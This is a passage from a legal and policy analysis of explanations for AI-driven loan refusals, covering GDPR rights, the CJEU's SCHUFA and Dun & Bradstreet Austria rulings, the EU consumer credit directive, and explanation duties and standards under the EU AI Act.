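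The research he cites on codes of conduct supports him. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had little effect on software engineers' day-to-day decisions. A meta-analysis of many studies found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless organisations made it part of their culture and enforced it.

The comparison is a little generous to medicine, because some of its most important rules followed terrible abuses, as Mittelstadt himself recounts. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. His account of AI is also out of date in one respect, since the EU now has a general AI law and none existed when he wrote. He also describes developers, whereas a lender is already a regulated business that must answer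 for its decisions, whoever wrote its software.

### Too many tools and too little guidance

Morley and colleagues describe principles as the "what" of AI ethics and tools as the "how". To find out whether software tools could supply the missing methods, they reviewed 425 sources and sorted the tools they found by ethical principle and by stage of development, from the first business case to monitoring a finished system.

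More tools were available for producing post-hoc explanations during testing than for any other purpose, and few covered deployment. Morley and colleagues suggest that explaining an output attracted researchers because it looked like a problem mathematics could solve. Most tools of every kind came with little guidance on how to use them. A developer could download SHAP and still not know whom the scores were for or how to present them in a letter. Tools like these therefore leave most of the choices in the OECD sentence unresolved.

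The review is from 2019, and it excluded tools built for a single industry and tools that companies keep private. It would therefore have missed software designed for lenders, which may be more practical.

*Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (Schiff, Rakova and Ayesh, 2021) offers six explanations for why companies don't act on their principles. The examples in the table apply them to the bank.

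| Explanation | What it might look like at the bank |
|---|---|
| Incentives | A clear explanation could lead to more complaints, and nobody earns a bonus for writing one |
| The complexity of AI's effects | Staff look at single refusals and miss the effect of refusing loans across a whole district |
| The divide between disciplines | Lawyers write about "meaningful" reasons, and engineers need something they can calculate |
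| Many hands | Modellers, managers and lawyers each think explaining is someone else's job |
| Poor management of knowledge | One team knows that the model handles short employment histories badly, but the team writing the letters does not |
| Too many tools | The developer has dozens of explanation methods and no basis for choosing one |

The last explanation can be reconciled with Morley and colleagues' call for more tools. They mainly wanted usable tools, and a large supply of poorly documented ones fits both accounts.

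Some critics see ethical principles as a way to delay regulation. Schiff and colleagues are more charitable, and see a company as a set of competing groups, some of them sincere, rather than a single actor with a plan. Their view fits the BBC better than an explanation based on bad faith. The two views lead to different remedies, since training and better communication would help a confused bank but not a cynical one. The result for the applicant may be the same, though, and a testable requirement with someone to enforce it would help in both cases.

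More recent research suggests that the gap remains. Ruster describes a 2024 study of large global firms that found few had put responsible AI into practice on any significant scale and that firms tended to over-engineer their principles. She notes a similar pattern in business ethics. A study of the largest US companies in the 1990s found that ethics codes were common and easy to adopt, but companies varied widely in how far they acted on them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), which reviews 161 studies from six years, reports "meaningful progress" as well as persistent challenges.

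### The case for vague wording

Vagueness can also be deliberate and sensible. The OECD's principles no doubt won wide endorsement partly because governments could sign up to them without agreeing on what a lender owes a refused applicant. Morley and colleagues call the consensus on AI principles fragile, because the documents use different terms and are not legally binding. But they consider it a necessary foundation, because it gives people a common benchmark for discussing and judging systems.

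Broad wording also lasts longer. If the OECD had required a list of weighted inputs in 2019, the rule would have suited a lending model but made little sense for a chatbot. A vague principle can still guide people inside a company. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) suggests using one as a "North Star", with internal auditors examining before release how a system might fall short of it.

The strongest support comes from law, which has long relied on open standards such as reasonable care. Statutes don't list every speed that is too fast for fog, so when a crash leads to a lawsuit, a court decides whether the driver was careless. Later drivers, insurers and courts can learn from the decision, and after enough cases the vague phrase acquires a fairly definite meaning. Perhaps "explainable" only needs time to do the same. Mittelstadt accepts that ambiguity can, at best, let people adapt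 a requirement to its context.

But the meaning of "reasonable care" became clearer because cases kept reaching court. Unlike someone hit by a car, an applicant who receives a misleading letter may not know that anything is wrong, and the letter may leave out the fact that would give her a case. The court rulings that would define the word could therefore be slow to arrive.

The defence works only if someone has both the authority and the knowledge to define the principle. That person needs the power to decide what the bank must do and to obtain its records. They also need to understand what explanation methods can and can't deliver, and what applicants can use. The bank's developers have much of the technical knowledge but no authority to decide what the bank owes its customers. Its internal auditors can see the records, but they work for the bank, which might prefer a lenient interpretation.

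Courts have the authority to define the requirement, and the EU's highest court has begun to interpret the explanation rules in data protection law. But judges depend on the cases and expert evidence that people bring them. Standards bodies have technical knowledge, but their texts usually bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them, and those for the EU AI Act are late. A regulator with technical staff and the power to inspect models probably comes closest to having both authority and technical knowledge. Several bodies could also share the work. For example, a law could require lenders to follow a particular standard, and a regulator could enforce it.

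A regulator could set a standard for explanations even if, as Bordt and colleagues argue, there is no uniquely correct explanation for an expert to find. Authorities do this with speed limits. They choose a limit that seems sensible for a street, and the police can then check whether drivers keep to it. For loan refusals, a regulator could set the explanation method and comparison group. The bank could still influence the result through its choice of model, but an examiner could repeat the calculation and check whether the result matched the refusal letter.

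## The right to "meaningful information" in EU data protection law

The EU's data protection rules on automated decisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced a 1995 directive in May 2018. They entitle the refused applicant to "meaningful information" about how the bank's system decides. But the articles that create this right never use the word "explanation", and lawyers argued for years about whether applicants like her were entitled to one.

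The GDPR calls the applicant a data subject, the person the data is about, and the bank a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Four articles and one recital matter to her. A recital is a numbered passage in the law's preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, but it creates no duties by itself. The wording in the table comes from *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court.

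| Provision | When it matters to the applicant | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When the bank collects data from her | "meaningful information about the logic involved", and "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing |
| Article 14(2)(g) | When the bank gets data about her from someone else | The same |
| Article 15(1)(h) | When she asks what the bank holds on her | The same |
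| Article 22(1) | When a system decides without a person | A right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects |
| Article 22(3) | When the bank relies on a contract or her consent to decide this way | Human intervention, and the right "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision" |
| Recital 71 | As a guide to reading Article 22 | A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

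Article 22(1) amounts to a ban with three exceptions. The bank may leave a decision to its system if that is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Articles 13 to 15 require the bank to provide "meaningful information" at least for decisions of this kind.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation", allowing people to ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them. They pointed to the words "meaningful information about the logic involved".

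Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. Their first argument was that only Recital 71 mentions an explanation. Article 22(3) lists the recital's other safeguards but not this one. The European Parliament had proposed including it in an earlier draft, so the omission looked deliberate.

Their second argument was that Article 13 requires the bank to inform the applicant when it obtains her data, before it has decided anything, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words and also refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests that it too calls for a forward-looking description. On this reading, the applicant could learn that the bank scores people on income and debt, but not why it refused her.

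Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed later the same year. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should at least let her use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate the general workings of a system from its individual results. For example, an applicant who knows the two-input formula used earlier and its cut-off can work out her own result.

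Wachter and her co-authors had the stronger argument about Recital 71, because legislators sometimes leave things out of an article on purpose. Their timing argument was weaker for Article 15, since an applicant can make her request after the refusal. The point about the formula is less helpful with a large neural network, because she would learn nothing from the network's parameters.

Other critics thought the right would achieve little even if it existed. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that it relies on individuals to pursue it, and they rarely have the time or expertise. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a text posted in 2025 but written before the Court's rulings, notes that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, Article 22 does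 not apply unless the employee merely rubber-stamps the recommendation.

### A credit score can be a decision

The first of two Court cases began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts how likely people are to pay what they owe. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her its score for her and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

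OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018, lost, and took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score was by itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that a credit score could itself be an automated decision. For this, there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court considered the term broad enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score therefore counts as a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

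The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to explain it but couldn't, because lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores. Under the ruling, the applicant can demand the information from SCHUFA.

This partly solves the problem of duties falling between a lender and its suppliers, but the solution depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about banks. If loan officers overturn 2 in every 100 refusals that a score suggests, the agency has almost certainly made a decision. If they overturn 40, it may not have, and the bank's own decision may also fall outside Article 22 because a person made it. The judgment sets no threshold between these cases, and an applicant has no obvious way to find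 out how often officers overturn scores.

The ruling also made the scoring itself unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applied. According to National Law Review, the Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores, not their calculation.

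### Ten euros a month

The second case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), was about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough, and she asked why.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. By then it had told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court found this too little for her to understand her score. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the agency had already done enough, so she went to court again.

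There were also clear signs that the agency's information was false. The score it had disclosed to CK suggested that she had very good credit, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who said that the agency should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
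- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

### What the Court said an explanation must contain

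The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", whose sense differs between the equally valid language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian one uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones emphasise importance. The English and German words can mean both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. It treated "logic" the same way, since the Czech version refers to procedure and the Polish one to principles.

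The Court then reasoned that the right exists because a person has to understand the reasons for a decision before she can contest it, which is essentially what Selbst and Powles had argued. On 27 February 2025 it held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

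Some national courts had required less. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an appeal court in Amsterdam thought it enough to disclose how much weight a system gives each factor across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Disclosing only these weights would now be hard to defend, because they don't explain an individual result. Even if income carries half the weight overall, a bad credit history may have decided a particular case.

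The Court did not adopt the expert's list as the standard either. It ruled that a controller cannot satisfy the requirement by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An accurate explanation can therefore fail the legal requirement if it is not understandable. A bank could not explain a refusal by sending the applicant its network's parameters. It also could not say that the network was too complicated to explain, since the Court held that complexity does not remove the duty. The two-input formula might still be acceptable because it is simple, but the applicant would also need to know the cut-off.

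The Court gave the example that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is roughly a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not use the term or require this method.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing anything more. Austrian law supported this argument, since it generally ruled out access that would compromise a business secret.

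The Court ruled that EU law does not permit such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person receives. The Court quoted another GDPR recital, under which protecting secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

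This suits the loan example because the applicant seldom needs the secret formula. She could learn that her card debt counted against her, and how much lower it would have had to be for approval, without seeing the formula. An agency might object that a competitor could reconstruct its model from thousands of such answers. The risk is real for simple models, since even one set of SHAP values can reveal the two-input formula. The ruling leaves the authority or court to assess that risk in each case.

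### What the ruling left open

The ruling settled the dispute of 2016 and 2017 in favour of a right to explanation, but *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), posted eight months later, still describes the right as implicit. The table applies the judgment to the bank and its applicant.

| Issue | What the Court decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she has a right to an explanation | Yes, for decisions under Article 22 | How strongly a lender must rely on a score |
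| What the bank explains | The procedure and principles "actually applied", and the result | How many factors to include |
| Form | Concise and intelligible; a complex formula is not enough | Whether anyone must test the letter on applicants |
| Accuracy | It must describe the processing that really took place | How close an approximation has to be |
| Method | Showing how changed data would alter the result can be enough | Whether feature attribution would also do, and which changes to report |
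| Comparison | Nothing | Whether to compare her with the average applicant, approved applicants or someone else |
| Checking | An authority or court examines disputed secrets | Who checks a letter that nobody disputes |

The words "actually applied" come closest to a requirement of faithfulness. They rule out an account like the one CK received, in which the disclosed score pointed to the opposite result. The Court held that the agency would have to explain the difference between that score and the one the operator had used. But most errors in explanations are less obvious. If the bank uses LIME, its letter describes a simpler calculation that approximates the network's results for similar applicants. A court could regard the main factors in that calculation as the principles actually applied, or as a guess about them, and the judgment supports either reading.

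*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) had already identified this weak point. It derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and the duties of company managers. Each area required different properties, and existing methods did not fully meet the requirements of any. The biggest gaps were in the correctness of explanations and in estimates of how confident one can be in them. A judge who strictly enforced "actually applied" might therefore find that no method for explaining the bank's network qualified.

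The example about changed data raises a different problem, because several changes would usually have reversed a refusal and the judgment does not require the bank to report more than one. The judgment also doesn't address whether the advice must remain valid when the applicant reapplies, even though counterfactuals can fail after small changes in a person's circumstances. This matters less for contesting a past decision, which was the Court's concern.

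The right is weakest when a person wants to check that the explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice did not include this condition in its answer. It noted that a separate part of Article 15 lets her check her personal data. The applicant can therefore find out that the bank has recorded three credit cards when she has one, but she may have no way to find out that card debt had little to do with the refusal. For that, she would have to persuade an authority or court to look at the model.

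CK's experience supports Edwards and Veale's doubts about relying on individuals to enforce this right. Her dispute concerned a contract worth €120 a year. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after an Austrian court first decided in her favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would persist that long. Her case may still help others, because a bank's lawyers can now check the judgment, before anyone complains, to see what an explanation must contain.

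Loredan (2026, *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*) looks for a remedy in Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. She found no earlier study that examined the right to an explanation from this angle. If the duty to explain also applies at the design stage, an authority could ask whether the bank considered explanations when it chose its model, without waiting for a refused applicant to sue. Article 25 would not prescribe a method, but it might stop the bank from arguing later that its network can't be explained.

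### A lower threshold for consumer credit

Borrowers in the EU recently gained a second right through *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which replaced the EU's rules on consumer credit. Member states had to adopt national laws implementing it by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" schemes, but not mortgages.

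Article 18(8) of the directive differs from the GDPR mainly in when it applies.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision "based solely on automated processing" with significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that "involves the use of automated processing of personal data" |
| Who must explain | The controller that made the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The creditor |
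| What the person receives | "meaningful information about the logic involved", its significance and its envisaged consequences | A "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| What she can do next | Obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision | Give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision |

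Suppose a loan officer receives an applicant's score of 540, reads her file for ten minutes and refuses her a loan. Under the GDPR, the bank could argue that a person made the decision, and the dispute would then be about how much the officer relied on the score. Under the directive, she can ask for an explanation as long as software helped to assess her. The right doesn't depend on a refusal, so an applicant approved for a smaller loan than she wanted could apparently ask for one too.

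The directive also makes the right harder to overlook. When a bank rejects an application, Article 18(9) requires it to tell the applicant without delay, to mention that it used automated processing, and to describe how she can contest the decision. This notice does not have to include the explanation, which she must request. If the bank rejected her because of a credit database check, under the recitals it should also tell her the result of the check and the categories of data involved.

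Making the creditor responsible brings back part of the problem that the SCHUFA ruling addressed. A bank that buys its scores must explain to the applicant a calculation it may never have seen. The applicant could seek explanations from the agency under the GDPR and from the bank under the directive, but would then have to combine the two answers. A bank would be wise to include in its contract a requirement that the agency help with explanations.

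The directive is only slightly more precise than the GDPR about what an explanation should contain. Under Recital 56, it should include "the main variables". Those words are not in the article itself, so a lawyer might repeat the old argument about Recital 71. That argument has less chance of success now that the Court has relied on a recital to recognise a right to explanation. Neither text specifies how many variables count as main ones or how to rank them.

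Górski thinks the directive deals well with the question of when the right applies but leaves its content far from clear. He points out that "logic" could mean anything from the bare fact that the bank used AI to a set of formulas. He treats the GDPR as an important guide to the directive because the two laws use such similar language. If courts agree, the requirements from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would probably apply to ordinary lending decisions that a person has reviewed. He also argues that the directive displaces the separate right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

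### Justifying a refusal

Górski objects to technical explanations on more basic grounds. He argues that developers invented them to improve their models, and that borrowers can do nothing with the weights or attribution scores they receive. He says a bank that sends them has complied only formally, and calls this "regulatory fiction". He wants lenders to justify their decisions as well as explain them.

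Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. Intuition or mood may influence a judge, but nobody asks for a record of her brain activity. The parties expect a judgment that sets out the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them. If she relied on an expert witness, she cannot simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a scoring system should likewise have to give reasons of its own.

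In the loan example, "card debt: minus 50" is a technical explanation. In a justification, the bank might tell the applicant that the law allows it to lend only to people who are likely to repay, that her card repayments take up a third of her income, and that its policy limits them to a quarter. She could dispute any of these statements, for example by saying that her repayments are lower or that the policy does not take into account that she is about to close the card.

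Górski cites research, some of it his own, in which lawyers saw the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP and were unsure how to interpret it. The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* had similar trouble. This is good evidence against sending people raw output, but it doesn't show that a plain sentence based on it would fail. Górski does not discuss *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under which a bank already cannot meet its duty by providing a complex formula. His criticism therefore applies more to current practice than to the law as the Court now reads it.

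The judgment also creates a difficulty for him. A judge's written reasons bind her in a way that a bank's letter does not bind the bank, because a higher court can overturn her decision if the reasons don't support it. A bank could write a good justification citing card debt for a refusal that its network had based on employment history. The ISO/IEC draft discussed earlier would accept this justification, since the grounds need not have caused the decision, but the bank's letter would not describe the principles "actually applied".

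Górski's position can accommodate this, because he asks for a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation. His suggestion that a language model could write the letters increases the risk. He acknowledges that such models can state false things convincingly, and proposes adding a layer of logical rules that encode experts' knowledge of the scoring system. Those rules would help only if the experts knew why the network had refused the applicant.

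One advantage of justification is that a lender's regulator could check it against the law without understanding SHAP. Article 18(3) of the directive limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant financial and economic information, and bars data from social networks. An official could compare the grounds in a refusal letter with those limits in a few minutes. The official would still need access to the model to find out whether those grounds had produced the refusal.

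## What the EU AI Act and its standards ask for

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires suppliers to document how their systems work. This would give an official more help in checking the bank's letter. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that regulators elsewhere have mostly produced.

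The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it under their own name, from the deployer, who uses it. In the loan example, the provider is the company that sells the scoring model, the deployer is the bank, and the applicant is the affected person. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

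### Who owes what to whom

The table compares the provisions that relate to explanation. Its wording for Articles 13 and 86 comes from the European Commission pages *Article 13* and *Article 86*, which include the July 2026 amendments.

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and the bodies that assess systems | Technical documentation, including the system's "general logic" |
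| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", with instructions for use |
| Article 14 | Provider, through the design | The people who oversee the system | The means to "correctly interpret" its output |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" |

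Only Article 86 gives the applicant information directly. The other provisions give information to officials, the bank and the loan officer, and she has no right to see it.

According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), the technical documentation covers design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *High-risk AI systems* that the supplier must write it before the system goes on the market. The documentation therefore describes how the model treats applicants in general and cannot explain why a particular applicant was later refused.

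Article 13 requires the supplier's instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A supplier whose network came with no explanation tool could argue that it had nothing to describe. It would still have to make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret a score. But the Act does not define "interpret", so it is unclear whether a loan officer who knows only that 540 is below the cut-off has interpreted the score. appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, sensibly lists explainability techniques as one way to meet these requirements, though Article 13 doesn't name any technique.

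The demand for accuracy is also uneven. The supplier's instructions must be "correct", and the loan officer must be able to interpret the output correctly, but the applicant's explanation only has to be "clear and meaningful". A court might well decide that a false explanation isn't meaningful. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice read similar words in the GDPR as requiring an account of the procedure "actually applied".

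These duties should help when suppliers refuse to disclose how their tools work, as the BBC's supplier did, at least for high-risk uses. They fit less well when the bank buys scores instead of a system. If a credit agency runs the model and sends the bank a number, the agency may be the deployer, while the bank takes the decision. Article 86 lets the applicant claim an explanation from a deployer that takes the decision itself, so each company could argue that the other owes her the explanation.

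### How the right to explanation was lost and restored

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 put requirements on the companies that make and use AI but gave no rights or remedies to the people affected, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024).

Nannini and colleagues traced the drafts that followed. In April 2022, European Parliament committees proposed letting officials request explanations during inspections. That September, Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed a right to explanation for individuals that would have covered the decision-making procedure, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data.

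The member states' representatives left this right out of their text of 25 November 2022. They instead strengthened the technical documentation, asked for instructions with illustrative examples, and added guidance on collecting and interpreting logs. They also weakened Article 14 by making the use of interpretation methods optional for the people overseeing a system. Nannini and colleagues concluded that the focus had moved away from users' demands for explanations and towards oversight and traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a system did.

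Negotiations continued after their review, and the text that Parliament approved in March 2024 included a right to explanation, now Article 86. It is less specific than the committee's version, because "the main elements of the decision" need not include the input data. The committee's wording would probably have revealed a mistake in the applicant's data. Under the final wording, she may have to use her GDPR right of access to find it.

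The emphasis on traceability still helps her somewhat, because a bank without records of its model could not explain an old refusal. But the drafters may have been wrong to treat records as a substitute for telling her anything.

### Whether Article 86 covers credit scoring

Sovrano and colleagues cite credit scoring as an example of a system listed in Annex III, and write that deployers must explain decisions that such systems support. Górski argues that the EU's consumer credit directive displaces Article 86. The two accounts mostly describe different paragraphs of Article 86, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that either misreads the Act.

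Article 86(1) applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those under point 2, which covers critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the electricity supply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). Article 86 therefore covers credit scoring, because point 5(b) lists systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score. Point 5(b) excludes only systems that detect financial fraud.

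Under Article 86(3), the right applies "only to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide it. Many borrowers already have it under the GDPR, the consumer credit directive, or both. The table applies the wording of all three laws to some possible cases. No court has yet ruled on how the three laws interact.

| The applicant's case | GDPR | Consumer credit directive | What is left for Article 86 |
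|---|---|---|---|
| The system alone refuses her a €5,000 consumer loan | Applies | Applies | Little or nothing |
| A loan officer reads the score and refuses the same loan | Doubtful | Applies | Little |
| A loan officer reads the score and refuses a mortgage | Doubtful | Does not apply | Probably the whole right, unless another EU law provides it |
| A fraud detection system blocks her application | Depends on whether a person decided | Probably does not apply | Nothing |

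Article 86 could matter most to a borrower in the mortgage case, where the dispute would probably be about how much the score counted. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, but Recital 171, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions "based mainly upon the output". If a loan officer gave the score about as much weight as a conversation with the applicant, the decision would seem to meet the article's test but not the recital's. Both tests are easier to meet than the GDPR's, which requires a decision based "solely" on automated processing.

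Under Article 86, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, but the affected person herself judges whether the effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights is adverse. This is unusually generous, and it means the bank could not refuse to explain simply by insisting that she was better off without the loan.

### The missing standards

The EU mostly leaves details such as how much transparency is "sufficient" to harmonised standards. These are voluntary, but once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it has its system presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act, and it later amended the request, as Smith recounts in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

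The draft most relevant to explanation is prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework" ("pr" marks a draft European standard). Its first part originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). The second part was to cover accuracy and robustness, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a 2025 project page from the German standards institute (DIN).

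The committee then divided the work differently. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still listed a third part on "Transparency and human oversight", but by August transparency and human oversight had become separate parts too.

| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft of May 2026, sent to national standards bodies for comment; not yet published as a standard |
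| 2 | Transparency | Listed as a draft, with a stated scope but no announced date |
| 3 | Human oversight | Draft published in Germany on 7 August 2026; public comments closed on 7 October |

The entries come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* for logging, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* for transparency, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for human oversight. The part most likely to say what a supplier must tell a bank about explaining scores therefore seems to be the least advanced. (Anyone using older commentary should check the titles, since "Part 2" has meant two different things.)

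The split may help software teams, because a requirement to log the model version is easy to test and a team can meet it without waiting for agreement on what an explanation is. But a bank could then have a published standard for its logs and none for its explanations, which would repeat the emphasis of the 2022 draft.

Even a finished transparency standard would do little to define the explanation given to the applicant. Its stated audience is mainly suppliers, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The presumption of compliance covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 11, 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, under "Remedies", so the bank would get no such presumption for its letter. ISO/IEC TS 6254 could supply vocabulary, but it also doesn't specify who an explanation is for.

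### New dates and little guidance

The high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore amended the law to postpone the rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into the products covered by Annex I.

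The regulation's recitals give two official reasons. The standards meant to give providers technical solutions were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising the Act and assessing whether systems comply. These delays had created "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

That is a fair reason to postpone a duty, because a supplier forced to comply in 2026 would have had to guess what "sufficiently transparent" meant, and a later standard could have made its work useless. But the new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply in December 2027 whether or not the transparency standard is ready. Meanwhile, applicants go another 16 months without whatever protection the rules would have given them.

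The postponement may not cover Article 86, because the postponed requirements are in the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is not. An applicant could argue that her right under Article 86 already applies, while the bank could reply that a right tied to high-risk systems makes little sense before the rules for those systems take effect. Banks will probably plan for December 2027.

Guidelines could fill some of the gap, but the ones the Commission has published deal with other questions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* cover Article 50, a separate set of duties that has applied since 2 August 2026. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, from May 2026, have a section on credit scoring. They cover which systems count as high-risk, so a bank can use them to check whether its model is covered,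 but not to decide what to write to a refused applicant.

Austria has gone further with *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses on Article 86 that a human rights research centre wrote for the Ministry of Social Affairs. It covers how to respond to a request for an explanation and how to tell people about the right. A national manual can't bind courts or other countries, though, so a bank that operates across the EU could still face different expectations. *The Right to Explanation*, a journal article from July 2025, also argues that Article 86 has structural weaknesses in its enforceability, and calls for tailored, context-sensitive ways of putting it into practice.

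### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

For software teams that have no standard to follow, Sovrano and colleagues offer a way to choose an explanation method that fits the law. They rate ten methods, including SHAP and LIME, on properties they think the Act requires, then combine the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each group of provisions.

They too treat explanations as answers to questions, but add that the law does not always require an explanation to be tailored to one person. An explanation can instead address a category, such as the average customer. This partly answers who must understand the bank's letter, and a tester could apply it, for instance by showing the letter to a sample of ordinary borrowers.

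For Article 86, their legal expert derived five properties in three groups:

- **Faithfulness:** the explanation names only factors that influenced the output (no false positives) and omits none that did (no false negatives).
- **Robustness:** similar applicants get similar explanations (stability), and nobody can easily manipulate the explanation (adversarial robustness).
- **Complexity:** the explanation contains few factors (sparsity).

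Each property has a weight, λ, which is 1 if the law makes it mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if it is partly required. For Article 86, adversarial robustness gets 0.5 and everything else gets 1. The ratings run from 1, meaning that a method lacks the property, to 5, meaning that it fully has it. The calculation divides each rating by 5 and takes a weighted average within each group:

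group score = sum of (λ × rating ÷ 5) ÷ sum of λ

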